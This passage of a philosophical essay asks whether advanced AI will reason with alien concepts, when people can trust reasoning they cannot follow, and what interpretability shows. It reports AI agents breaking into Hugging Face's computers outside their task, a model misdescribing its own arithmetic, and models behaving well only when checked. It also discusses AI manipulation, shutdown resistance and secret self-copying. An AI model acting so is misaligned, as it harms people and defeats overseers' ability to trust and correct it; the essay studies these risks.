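The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. For example, a formula that predicts house prices from floor area has one number, the price of an extra square metre. The curve then drops into a valley, where models attempt harder tasks but lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite correspond to anything. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah had found the image-recognition network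 InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to keep rising until models reached roughly human ability, and suggested that it would then fall as models began to use concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

If the curve is right, early success in interpretability is poor evidence of later success. Models might become easier to understand for years, then harder just as they became most dangerous. But the evidence that Hubinger reports concerns only the rise. Nobody in 2019 had a general system with abilities beyond a human's to examine, so the final drop was a guess. The single horizontal axis is also a simplification. If abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, one model could be past the peak in mathematics and still in the valley in dealing with people.

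Hubinger himself thinks the drop appears only because the curve assumes an unaided human overseer, and that an overseer with help from AI systems might find the models just as clear or clearer. Olah also believed that people could in principle turn a whole network into code they could understand, though the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The network's workings would then take very long to read, but people could still understand its concepts.

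*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that builds on the same curve, argues that the drop should depend on the kind of concept. For tables, dogs and other things people perceive, the features people use may be the best way to predict what counts as one, so a more advanced machine may have no better concepts to switch to. Theoretical concepts are less stable. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics many times, but we still use their concept of a dog. If our best theories are still far from the truth, a machine that models the world more accurately will stop using their concepts. New concepts take computing power to develop, but some make up for it by making hard problems easy, and the computing power needed matters less as machines grow more powerful.

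According to the essay, machines are also likely to invent many concepts for particular purposes. A piece of wood counts as a pawn only because people play chess, and machines with their own tasks would have reason to invent thousands of similar categories.

These arguments give good reason to expect new concepts, though not necessarily unlearnable ones. A child can learn what a pawn is in a few minutes, so such categories may be difficult mostly because there are so many of them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives an example of the theoretical kind. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the device relies on laws of nature they didn't know. This would leave them vulnerable to whoever built it. But people later discovered those laws and now teach them in schools.

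### Learning without human examples

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), predict that agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, because imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They expect this to change how the agents think as well as what they know.

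A language model that writes out its reasoning can, in principle, carry out any computation, because it can store each intermediate result as text and read it back. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for this. A system free to learn how to think might instead use its own symbols, or long lists of numbers that it can adjust smoothly. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, generated a hundred million more, and learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

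Silver and Sutton also argue from history that a machine that only imitates people would inherit our present mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. They acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

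Experiments with cooperating agents lend some support to the claim about language. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who started with agents that communicated in human language and then rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but stayed useful to the agents. Sensors may also lead machines to concepts that people lack. An electronic nose records a smell as the combined response of several gas detectors over time, so a network that learns from it may sort smells into categories that people have no word for and cannot sense.

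A machine could use a new medium without using new concepts, though. Someone who switches from Roman to Arabic numerals calculates much faster but still thinks about the same numbers. A machine could likewise reason in long lists of numbers about familiar things such as trees and prices. People would need a way to decode the lists, but they would recognize the thoughts once decoded. Silver and Sutton's history is more direct evidence for new concepts, although people made every advance in it themselves. It gives good reason to expect that machines will find concepts we lack, and some reason to hope that we could learn them.

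### How principles extend to new cases

A machine could also share our concepts but apply them to new situations in ways no person would. This is Pachocki's main concern in *An Alien Mind*. He defines value alignment as a model holding high-level principles and acting reasonably on them, even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. As models become more capable, they work with higher-level concepts in settings less and less like their training. People then have to predict how the models will extend "be honest" or "stay within your task" to cases nobody covered.

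His example is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents respected the boundary against tricking people into helping them, but they did many other things outside their task that went against the spirit of what training had taught them in other settings. Most people who understood why they shouldn't trick an employee would also see why they shouldn't break into the company's computers, but the agents didn't draw that conclusion.

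Pachocki describes two ways of training principles into a model, each with a weakness. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but the result is unreliable in situations the rewards didn't cover. They can also draw on the decent ways of thinking a model has absorbed from human writing, but intensive training towards difficult goals can teach the model to reinterpret good-sounding thoughts so that they permit whatever achieves the goal. An overseer would then recognise every concept in the model's reasoning and still be wrong about what it would do.

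Pachocki bases his caution on the different process that produces machine intelligence. That is a good reason not to assume that machines generalise as people do, but it doesn't show that they generalise differently. Different processes sometimes reach the same result, as when octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. The Hugging Face case is better evidence, and it concerns conduct that anyone can describe in plain words. Pachocki says that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime OpenAI has to rely on tests, and he reports that its main one, reading the chain of thought, is becoming less dependable.

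### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues offer an apparent mathematical proof that concepts beyond human description must exist, but it proves a much weaker claim.

Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all states that some part of a network can be in, and assume for now that there are infinitely many. A property, such as "the model is thinking of Paris", divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so we can treat it as a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. Every subset counts as a property, however arbitrary. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. We can list them all as $d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots$, from shortest to longest, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order.

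Georg Cantor's diagonal argument then produces a property that the list leaves out. Pick a different state $z_n$ to go with each description $d_n$, and define

$$P = \{\, z_n : z_n \text{ does not have the property that } d_n \text{ describes} \,\}$$

Each $z_n$ is in $P$ exactly when it lacks the property that $d_n$ describes, so $d_n$ doesn't describe $P$. Therefore no description on the list picks out $P$. (The definition of $P$ above isn't on the list, because it refers to what all the descriptions mean, and a precise language can't define that for itself.) Cantor's theorem implies that the properties without a description vastly outnumber those with one.

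Real networks store numbers to a limited number of digits, so $\mathcal{Z}$ is finite. With $N$ possible states there are $2^N$ properties, and anyone with enough time could describe each one by listing its states. But as Pierucci and colleagues point out, the length of the descriptions remains a problem. There are fewer than $2^{N-10}$ strings of zeros and ones shorter than $N-10$ digits, so fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that short. A group of 300 on-off units has $N = 2^{300}$ states, so nearly all of its properties would take more digits to write down than there are atoms in the observable universe.

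But almost all of these properties are arbitrary boundaries, not representations. The same argument applies to any object with enough possible states, including a human brain, but nobody concludes from it that people think in indescribable concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts.

Another difficulty is that the weights of a trained network are a finite description. Any distinction the network computes can be specified by giving the weights and adding a phrase such as "the states in which this component's output exceeds 0.7". Pierucci and colleagues count such a phrase as a description. They also require that researchers be able to say how to locate a representation before it counts as identified, and those instructions are a finite description too. So every distinction a real model uses has a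 finite description. Some of these distinctions may still mean nothing to anyone who reads their descriptions, but the cardinality argument doesn't bear on that.

Their point about how researchers search for concepts is more useful. They ask why interpretability keeps finding familiar representations, such as sentiment or refusal, when so many others are possible. This is partly because the usual methods begin with a human concept and look for its counterpart in the model. Even the more open-ended methods tend to count a discovery as successful when someone can name it. A search of this kind would miss alien concepts, so its results would look much the same whether or not the model had any.

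### Whether a wholly alien scheme makes sense

Some philosophers reject the idea of a completely alien ontology on conceptual rather than empirical grounds. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot make sense of there being a set of concepts wholly untranslatable into ours.

Davidson begins by asking what a rival scheme would be. The usual answer is that it organises or fits the world in its own way. He replies that we can only organise something made up of separate things, such as the clothes in a wardrobe, and that a language that sorts the same things as ours will have much in common with ours. And a scheme that fits the evidence is simply true. A wholly alien scheme would then have to be a language whose sentences are largely true but impossible to translate.

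Davidson thinks our grasp of truth doesn't allow for a language we could never translate. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he holds that an account of truth for a language must yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the foreign sentence into our own language, and without that translation we have no idea what it would be for the sentence to be true. Any evidence that we could never interpret a creature's noises would equally be evidence that they weren't speech.

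Davidson is almost as sceptical about partial failure of translation. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have misjudged the position of a mast, or she may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To interpret her at all, we have to assume that most of her beliefs are true and agree with ours. Given that agreement, Davidson argues, we need not conclude that she has different concepts rather than just different opinions.

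Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people whose mental age never passes nine. They can never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, though other people can. Nagel imagines a world in which everyone is like this. We could translate their language into part of ours, but much of ours would have no translation into theirs. If one of them wondered whether there were truths they could never understand, he would be right to think so, and a follower of Davidson among them who called the thought meaningless would be wrong. Beings whose understanding exceeded ours in the same way could say that some truths are beyond us, and Nagel sees no reason why this would become false if those beings did not exist.

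The example also raises a doubt about Deutsch's account, on which such people must be held back by speed, memory or missing knowledge. It isn't obvious that notebooks, computers and good teaching would be enough for them to understand Gödel's theorem.

Nagel's case shows that one group can fail to understand another on some subjects, even when the second group understands the first. That is enough to keep Yudkowsky's 2024 position defensible. The case doesn't support the idea of a mind with which we share nothing, because Nagel's nine-year-olds share a great deal with everyone else. Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that AI is completely alien looks much harder to defend for systems that hold long conversations in English and say mostly true things.

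Davidson's argument has two other limits when applied to machines. First, it concerns how we interpret speakers, but researchers can also find a distinction inside a model before they can translate it, by altering the model's internals and seeing what changes. If the alteration reliably changes what the model does, an overseer has reason to care about the distinction, whether or not a philosopher would call it a concept. Second, fluent and truthful conversation can't rule out Wentworth's quantum predictor, which would pass every test of interpretation that Davidson describes. Davidson's argument supports what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call outward familiarity, but a plan that searches a model's representations for deception depends on inward familiarity.

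## Whether to rely on reasoning that nobody can follow

People won't be able to follow some machine reasoning, whatever concepts it uses, if only because there is too much of it. An overseer who has a conclusion without the reasoning can still ask how often that source's conclusions are true. Some philosophers think a good enough track record is all anyone needs. Others think people who rely on it alone give up something that accuracy can't replace.

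### Reliability as a substitute for understanding

The problem is usually called *epistemic opacity*, a name the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave it. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every step that bears on whether the result is right. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those steps. He was writing about computer simulations. A large climate model performs more arithmetic in a second than anyone could read in a lifetime, though each operation is simple.

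Speed isn't the only thing that keeps people from following a process. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, also mentions processes with no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. A trained neural network is a borderline case, because its weights specify the whole calculation but nobody wrote down a method.

The term "essential opacity" covers both reasoning that would take several lifetimes to read and reasoning that relies on a concept people can't learn, but the two need different remedies.

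Humphreys concluded that science can no longer treat human abilities as the measure of knowledge, because computers are now the better authorities in a growing number of fields. People therefore need a way to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposes one called computational reliabilism. It adapts an older theory, *process reliabilism*, under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a cup on the table can reasonably believe it is there without knowing anything about the visual cortex. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can likewise trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process.

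They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists vary the assumptions of a model to see whether the result survives.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Earlier simulations that used the same techniques did well or badly.
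- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the model and its results make sense.

These grounds for trust fit a climate model better than a language model. A climate model is supposed to solve known equations, so people can verify it against them, but nobody has equations for giving good advice. Robustness is also less informative for language models, since several may agree because they learned from the same text. Expert judgement helps only on questions where experts can still tell a good answer from a bad one. Trust in advanced AI therefore depends mostly on validation and past performance, and both require questions whose answers people can eventually check.

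### When another's judgement should replace one's own

*Deference* means adopting another's conclusion because they reached it, without following their reasons. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, gives an influential account of when it makes sense to defer to governments and other practical authorities. In Raz's view, an authority is normally legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. She then lets the directive replace some of her own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them.

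In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief. She argued that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons on the matter.

It may seem odd to set one's own reasons aside, since more evidence is usually better. A calculation shows why it can make sense. Suppose that a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, a machine answers them correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so when they disagree,

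$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.320} \approx 0.89$$

Out of 1,000 questions, they disagree on 320. The machine is right on 285 of these and the person on 35.

To improve on the machine, the person has to overrule it in enough of those 35 cases without overruling it in many of the others. Suppose she overrules it whenever she feels certain, which happens in 80 per cent of the disagreements where she is right and only 10 per cent of those where she is wrong. Even with instincts this good, she would correct 28 of the machine's errors and introduce about 29 of her own, so she would do slightly better by never overruling it.

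The figure of 0.89 assumes that the machine's errors are independent of the person's. The machine would be right in every disagreement if it erred only on questions she also got wrong, and in 86 per cent of disagreements if it erred only on questions she got right. However their errors overlap, the questions that only the machine gets right always outnumber those that only the person gets right by the difference in their accuracy, here 25 in every 100 questions. So whichever is more accurate overall is also more likely to be right when they disagree.

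Jennifer Lackey, a critic of Zagzebski, objects that someone who has replaced all her own reasons has none left for recognising an outrageous claim. A patient should question a prescription for a hundred times the usual dose, however good the doctor's record. The arithmetic supports Lackey. If the person felt certain that the machine was wrong in only 1 per cent of the cases where it was right, overruling it whenever she felt certain would correct 28 errors and introduce about three. It is therefore sensible to defer on close questions while keeping the right to object to glaring mistakes. But a conclusion from a much more capable machine might look outrageous and still be correct, just as quantum mechanics would have looked outrageous in 1800.

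Raz and Zagzebski were writing about human authorities, and it isn't obvious that a machine can be one. On a common view, an expert deliberately passes on a belief by telling someone, and a machine may have neither beliefs nor intentions. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that this view is too narrow and that AI systems can be authorities. This seems right for the purposes of the calculation, which uses only how often each party is correct. We can also learn from an expert who didn't intend to tell us anything, as when we read a dead scientist's private notebooks.

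Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics. He called this the principle of epistemic deference. However, people would have access only to what the machine tells them. It could have accurate beliefs and report different ones, either because training rewarded pleasing answers or because it had aims of its own. Whether to defer therefore depends on the accuracy of the machine's statements, which superior intelligence doesn't guarantee.

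### Whether a track record carries over

The figure of 95 per cent has to come from questions whose answers people could check. Suppose that the machine's accuracy falls to 60 per cent on questions nobody can check, while the person's stays at 70. Then

$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.30}{0.60 \times 0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.18}{0.46} \approx 0.39$$

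Someone who keeps deferring will now be wrong in most disagreements, although she is following the same policy that served her so well before.

She can't tell from the rate of disagreement whether to trust the machine far more than herself or somewhat less. The change raises that rate from 32 to 46 per cent of questions, but harder questions may also affect her own accuracy. If the machine stayed at 95 per cent and she dropped to 55, they would disagree on 45.5 per cent of questions, and the machine would be right in 94 per cent of those disagreements.

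A defender of reliability can point out that everyone extends track records to new cases. We trust an aeroplane on today's flight because of its past flights, and a doctor with a new patient because of her past patients. A general doubt about whether the future will resemble the past would count against all knowledge, including what people work out for themselves. Some answers that nobody can check today can also be checked later, as forecasts can, so researchers can record a machine's answers and check them then.

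There are more specific reasons to doubt trained models. Training can reward correct answers only where someone or something can recognise them. Elsewhere it rewards answers that look right to whoever is judging. As a small example, Claude 3.5 Haiku says it adds numbers by the method taught in school, when it actually uses a different one. The training that made a model reliable on questions we can check may therefore stop working on questions we can't.

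A capable model may also be able to tell when people can check its answers. A thermometer reads the same whether or not anyone can check it, which is part of why its past readings are good evidence of how reliable later ones will be. If a model has reason to behave well only when people can check it, even a perfect record on the questions they can check is weak evidence of how it behaves on the rest.

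Someone who understands how a method works can predict where it will fail. In Haiku's addition, for example, if the rough estimate became too imprecise on larger sums but the last digit stayed correct, the errors would be multiples of ten. A person who knows the method can work this out without testing any large sums, but a record of correct answers to small sums gives no reason to expect it.

A reliabilist can accept all this and treat understanding as one more way of assessing reliability, worth having only when it improves our estimate of how often a source will be right.

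### What a proof provides besides the answer

In mathematics, we can ask whether understanding a result has value beyond confirming it, because a result can be almost beyond doubt while nobody understands it. In a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step. The Hindustan Times, reporting on the machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, notes that convincing people of a result used to mean explaining it, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check a proof. Software can now certify a proof before anyone understands its ideas.

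The proof of the four-colour theorem raised this issue decades earlier. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that the smallest such map could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

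The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*: a person can go through it and see that it works. Nobody had gone through the computer's part. Confidence in that part rested partly on evidence that the machine and its program had worked properly, much as confidence in a physics experiment rests on the apparatus.

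Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon first proves many results in the usual way. Later he starts to justify some results by saying that the proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself. The others can reconstruct only some of these results, but they respect Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was the same kind of step, with better evidence behind it.

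Simon's colleagues have confirmed only the results they could reconstruct, so the track record is limited evidence for the results they can't. A formal proof removes much of this problem, because the proof checker Lean applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a genius or from a machine that guesses, and mathematicians no longer need to trust the source. The four-colour proof is too long to read, but mathematicians knew exactly what the computer was doing and why that settled the matter, so the case doesn't test what happens when the ideas themselves are beyond people.

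The mathematician William Thurston thought worries like Tymoczko's missed what troubled people most about the four-colour theorem. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. People also wanted to understand why it was true. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that theorems are a means to that. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) similarly describes theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its product.

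Thurston had seen answers arrive faster than other mathematicians could understand them. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of results about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He wrote them up in a style that outsiders found intimidating, and within a few years people were leaving the subject, though much remained to be discovered. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and that field grew. He concluded that people had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proofs.

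Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar argument about AI in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). One of them, Terence Tao, published the letter on his blog on 11 September. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), this was three days after OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

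The letter describes solving problems as a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it almost always required a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the idea over many years until it was fit for a textbook. The signatories fear that machines could "destroy fertile ground" if they produce true-or-false verdicts without this process. They add that ideas from AI would never become fully alive unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the field.

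In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede argue that intelligible proofs matter for how mathematicians know a theorem is true. Mathematicians often take one another's results on trust, but anyone with enough training can check a traditional proof for themselves, which gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anybody's word. De Toffoli and Duede also reject the view that formal proof is the ideal and ordinary proofs only approximate it. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but they communicate ideas.

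Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the letter in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He sees verified machine proofs as a further extension of this practice, and describes understanding as, in some sense, a luxury.

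The comparison with finite simple groups is imperfect because people wrote the parts of that proof and could explain them to others, even though no one person has absorbed the whole. There may be nobody who can explain a machine proof. According to Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper relaying a *Financial Times* report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had made his own work easier. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. This supports Nguyen's claim that results can be useful without understanding, and also shows how new the situation is.

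Nguyen also compares mathematical problem-solving with finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now something any phone can do. Few people regret losing the old skill. But relying on satellite navigation is justified because users check it whenever they arrive where they meant to go, so the comparison is a poor guide to questions where no such check exists.

In a reply that appears alongside Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan accepts the letter's distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. He objects that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing results, so it would be strange to blame machines for doing this efficiently. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while staying limited in other ways. If machines also learn to explain, the gap between proof and understanding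 may be temporary.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to sign the letter, disputes its claim about what mathematics is for. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to call either temperament wrong.

Even so, a story from his childhood supports part of the letter. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube. He wrote out the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, took the differences between neighbours (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), and then the differences again, which were all 6. He noticed that doing this with $n$th powers always eventually gives a constant, $n!$ (the product of the whole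 numbers from 1 to $n$). This brought him no closer to proving the theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when he later met it in class, which being handed a correct proof at the start would not have done.

The argument over mathematics therefore gives two reasons to want understanding. The first is that understanding may be part of the aim of an activity, as Thurston and the medallists believe, in which case no amount of reliability can replace it. This applies to mathematics and probably to much of science and education. The second is that understanding helps people check results, which matters more to someone who needs to know whether a drug is safe. The *Hindustan Times* points out that medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, so people in those fields have a greater need for understanding as a check.

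### Questions that nothing outside can settle

Questions of value and philosophy have no proof checker like Lean either, and waiting to see the results may not help. If an AI concludes that some way of influencing voters is acceptable, no later measurement will show whether it was right. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, considers this problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity.

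Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to cases they weren't made for. People start with judgements about familiar cases, propose a principle that fits them, test it on strange cases, and revise either the principle or the judgements until the two agree as well as possible. Philosophers call the result *reflective equilibrium*. Machine learning has a similar problem, *out-of-distribution generalisation*, which means performing well on inputs unlike those in training. This problem underlies Pachocki's worry about how models will extend their principles.

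He calls the philosophy he wants from AI "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, two careful people could start with the same values, refine them differently and reach opposite answers about whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care deeply about extending their values in their own way, even though they don't fully understand what that way is. If so, teaching an AI to do ethics would be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture.

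This is a problem for Bostrom's principle, because a superior vantage point helps with questions whose answers don't depend on the observer. If the right answer to a moral question depends on what people would accept after reflection, a machine's only advantage is in predicting their reflection, and it might not be inclined to use that advantage. Someone who believes in objective moral truth will reply that a superintelligence could find that truth more reliably than we can. Even then, people would have no independent way to confirm that it had found it.

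Carlsmith separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the ability eventually, and thinks developers should worry more about whether the AIs will use it.

His main example is manipulation. People care about whether an AI persuades them or manipulates them, and he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs came to manipulate humanity systematically. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case, and philosophers don't have a good account of what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion. A highly capable AI will face this question constantly, because it will be able to predict how people respond to almost anything it says.

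Carlsmith gives three reasons why asking people what to do may not work for an AI. The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand, or there may not be enough time. The AI may also be able to tell that one way of presenting the question will lead to a "yes" and another to a "no". It then has to decide which ways of influencing people's answer are legitimate before it can consult them, and that is the question it wanted to ask.

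Carlsmith warns against concluding that people must solve all of philosophy before they build advanced AI. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe. Less may also be at stake when it is unclear how a concept applies. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive. No subtle philosophy is needed to condemn many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or secretly copying itself to other computers. The dangerous mistakes are the ones people can't later correct, and manipulation is one of them because it can damage people's ability to notice that anything is wrong.

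### Safe behaviour from unfamiliar motives

Carlsmith argued in a November 2025 essay that good behaviour in the past could make an AI trustworthy even if its values and concepts differ from ours. The essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training and to catastrophe once the AI is powerful.

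Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be alien to some extent. He also grants that an AI that reshaped the world with extreme force to satisfy slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing people care about. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, which can tolerate more error. These AIs mainly have to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, when they become available.

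He compares two tasks that use the concept of a cat. A program that sorts photographs can have a rather inhuman concept and still label nearly every real photograph correctly. A program that searches for the most cat-like image possible will end up at extreme cases, where even a small difference between its concept and ours may produce an image we wouldn't recognise as a cat. Rejecting dishonest actions seems more like sorting photographs, because the AI only has to recognise that an action is dishonest, not make the world as honest as it can.

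Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. He supposes that caring about honesty keeps the first AI safe. The second will be safe too if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it meets. People already rely on this kind of partial agreement, since two honest friends may disagree about contrived cases but agree about nearly everything that comes up. Carlsmith applies the same argument to an AI that extends its concepts by "schmilosophy", an inhuman way of doing philosophy. Its starting point and its way of reasoning only have to produce safe behaviour together on the inputs that matter.

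This is a reliabilist argument about motives, and Carlsmith is right to reject the inference from "alien" to "catastrophic". Wentworth's extreme case made that inference easier because it involved agents far more powerful than people. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still partly restrict and which could help make their successors safe. As evidence, he points out that current models behave well on many inputs unlike their training, however strange their mechanisms are.

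He also admits that alien motives make behaviour harder to predict. An AI that wants some long-term result has a reason to look for actions that its concept of honesty permits but ours would forbid. Its concept might also fail when the AI adopts a new ontology, as a definition of lying based on Newtonian physics might fail for a mind that thinks in quantum mechanics. And his argument assumes that the AI isn't behaving well in training merely to mislead its developers.

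The comparison with cats has another weakness. People can check the program's answer on any photograph, so they can measure how well its concept matches theirs on unfamiliar ones. They can't do this for the cases of manipulation in Carlsmith's later essay, which are too complicated for them to judge. An AI's concept of manipulation could match people's on every case they can assess and differ on the ones they can't, and a powerful AI would meet such cases every day.

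The number of cases matters as well. Suppose that schmonesty leads to a dangerous action in only one out of a million risky situations. If the AI meets a million independent situations of this kind, the chance of at least one dangerous action is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

Carlsmith argues that if failures are rare, most copies of the AI would still follow instructions and could help deal with the few that didn't. This is plausible if the copies fail independently. But identical copies have the same concepts, so a situation that misleads one may mislead them all. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty are less likely to be misled by the same situation.

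Despite his argument, Carlsmith says that relying on strange motives to stop AIs smarter than people from seizing power seems extremely dangerous. If people have to do it with early systems, he says, they should move to another arrangement as quickly as they can.

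## What the inside of current models shows

How often people will have to rely on reasoning they find strange depends partly on how different machine reasoning turns out to be from human reasoning. Researchers can measure some of these differences in existing models, but so far they have explained only small parts of what the models do.

### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda and colleagues (2023) recovered a network's whole method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a very small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is equivalent to adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

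A twelve-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 90. On the clock, 90 degrees is 3 o'clock, which is the correct time eight hours after 7 o'clock.

The network holds each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry:

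$$\begin{aligned} \cos(\alpha+\beta) &= \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta\\ \sin(\alpha+\beta) &= \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta \end{aligned}$$

For 210 and 240 degrees, the formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which belong to 90 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total angle. On the twelve-hour clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, and on a 113-hour clock the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network separates the right answer more clearly by using five dials that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. If our clock had a second dial on which each hour took up 150 degrees, 2 and 4 would score −0.87 on that dial, giving each a combined score of 0. The combined score for 3 would be 2, and no wrong answer would score more than 1.

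Nanda and colleagues found that the network could no longer add when they deleted the activity belonging to the five dials, but that it added at least as well as before when they deleted everything else instead.

Few people would have guessed that a network would add this way, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the method. Although it differs from how people usually add, it uses only concepts we already have. The researchers' existing knowledge of the mathematics of waves and rotations helped them recognize the method, since the network's activity might otherwise have looked like noise.

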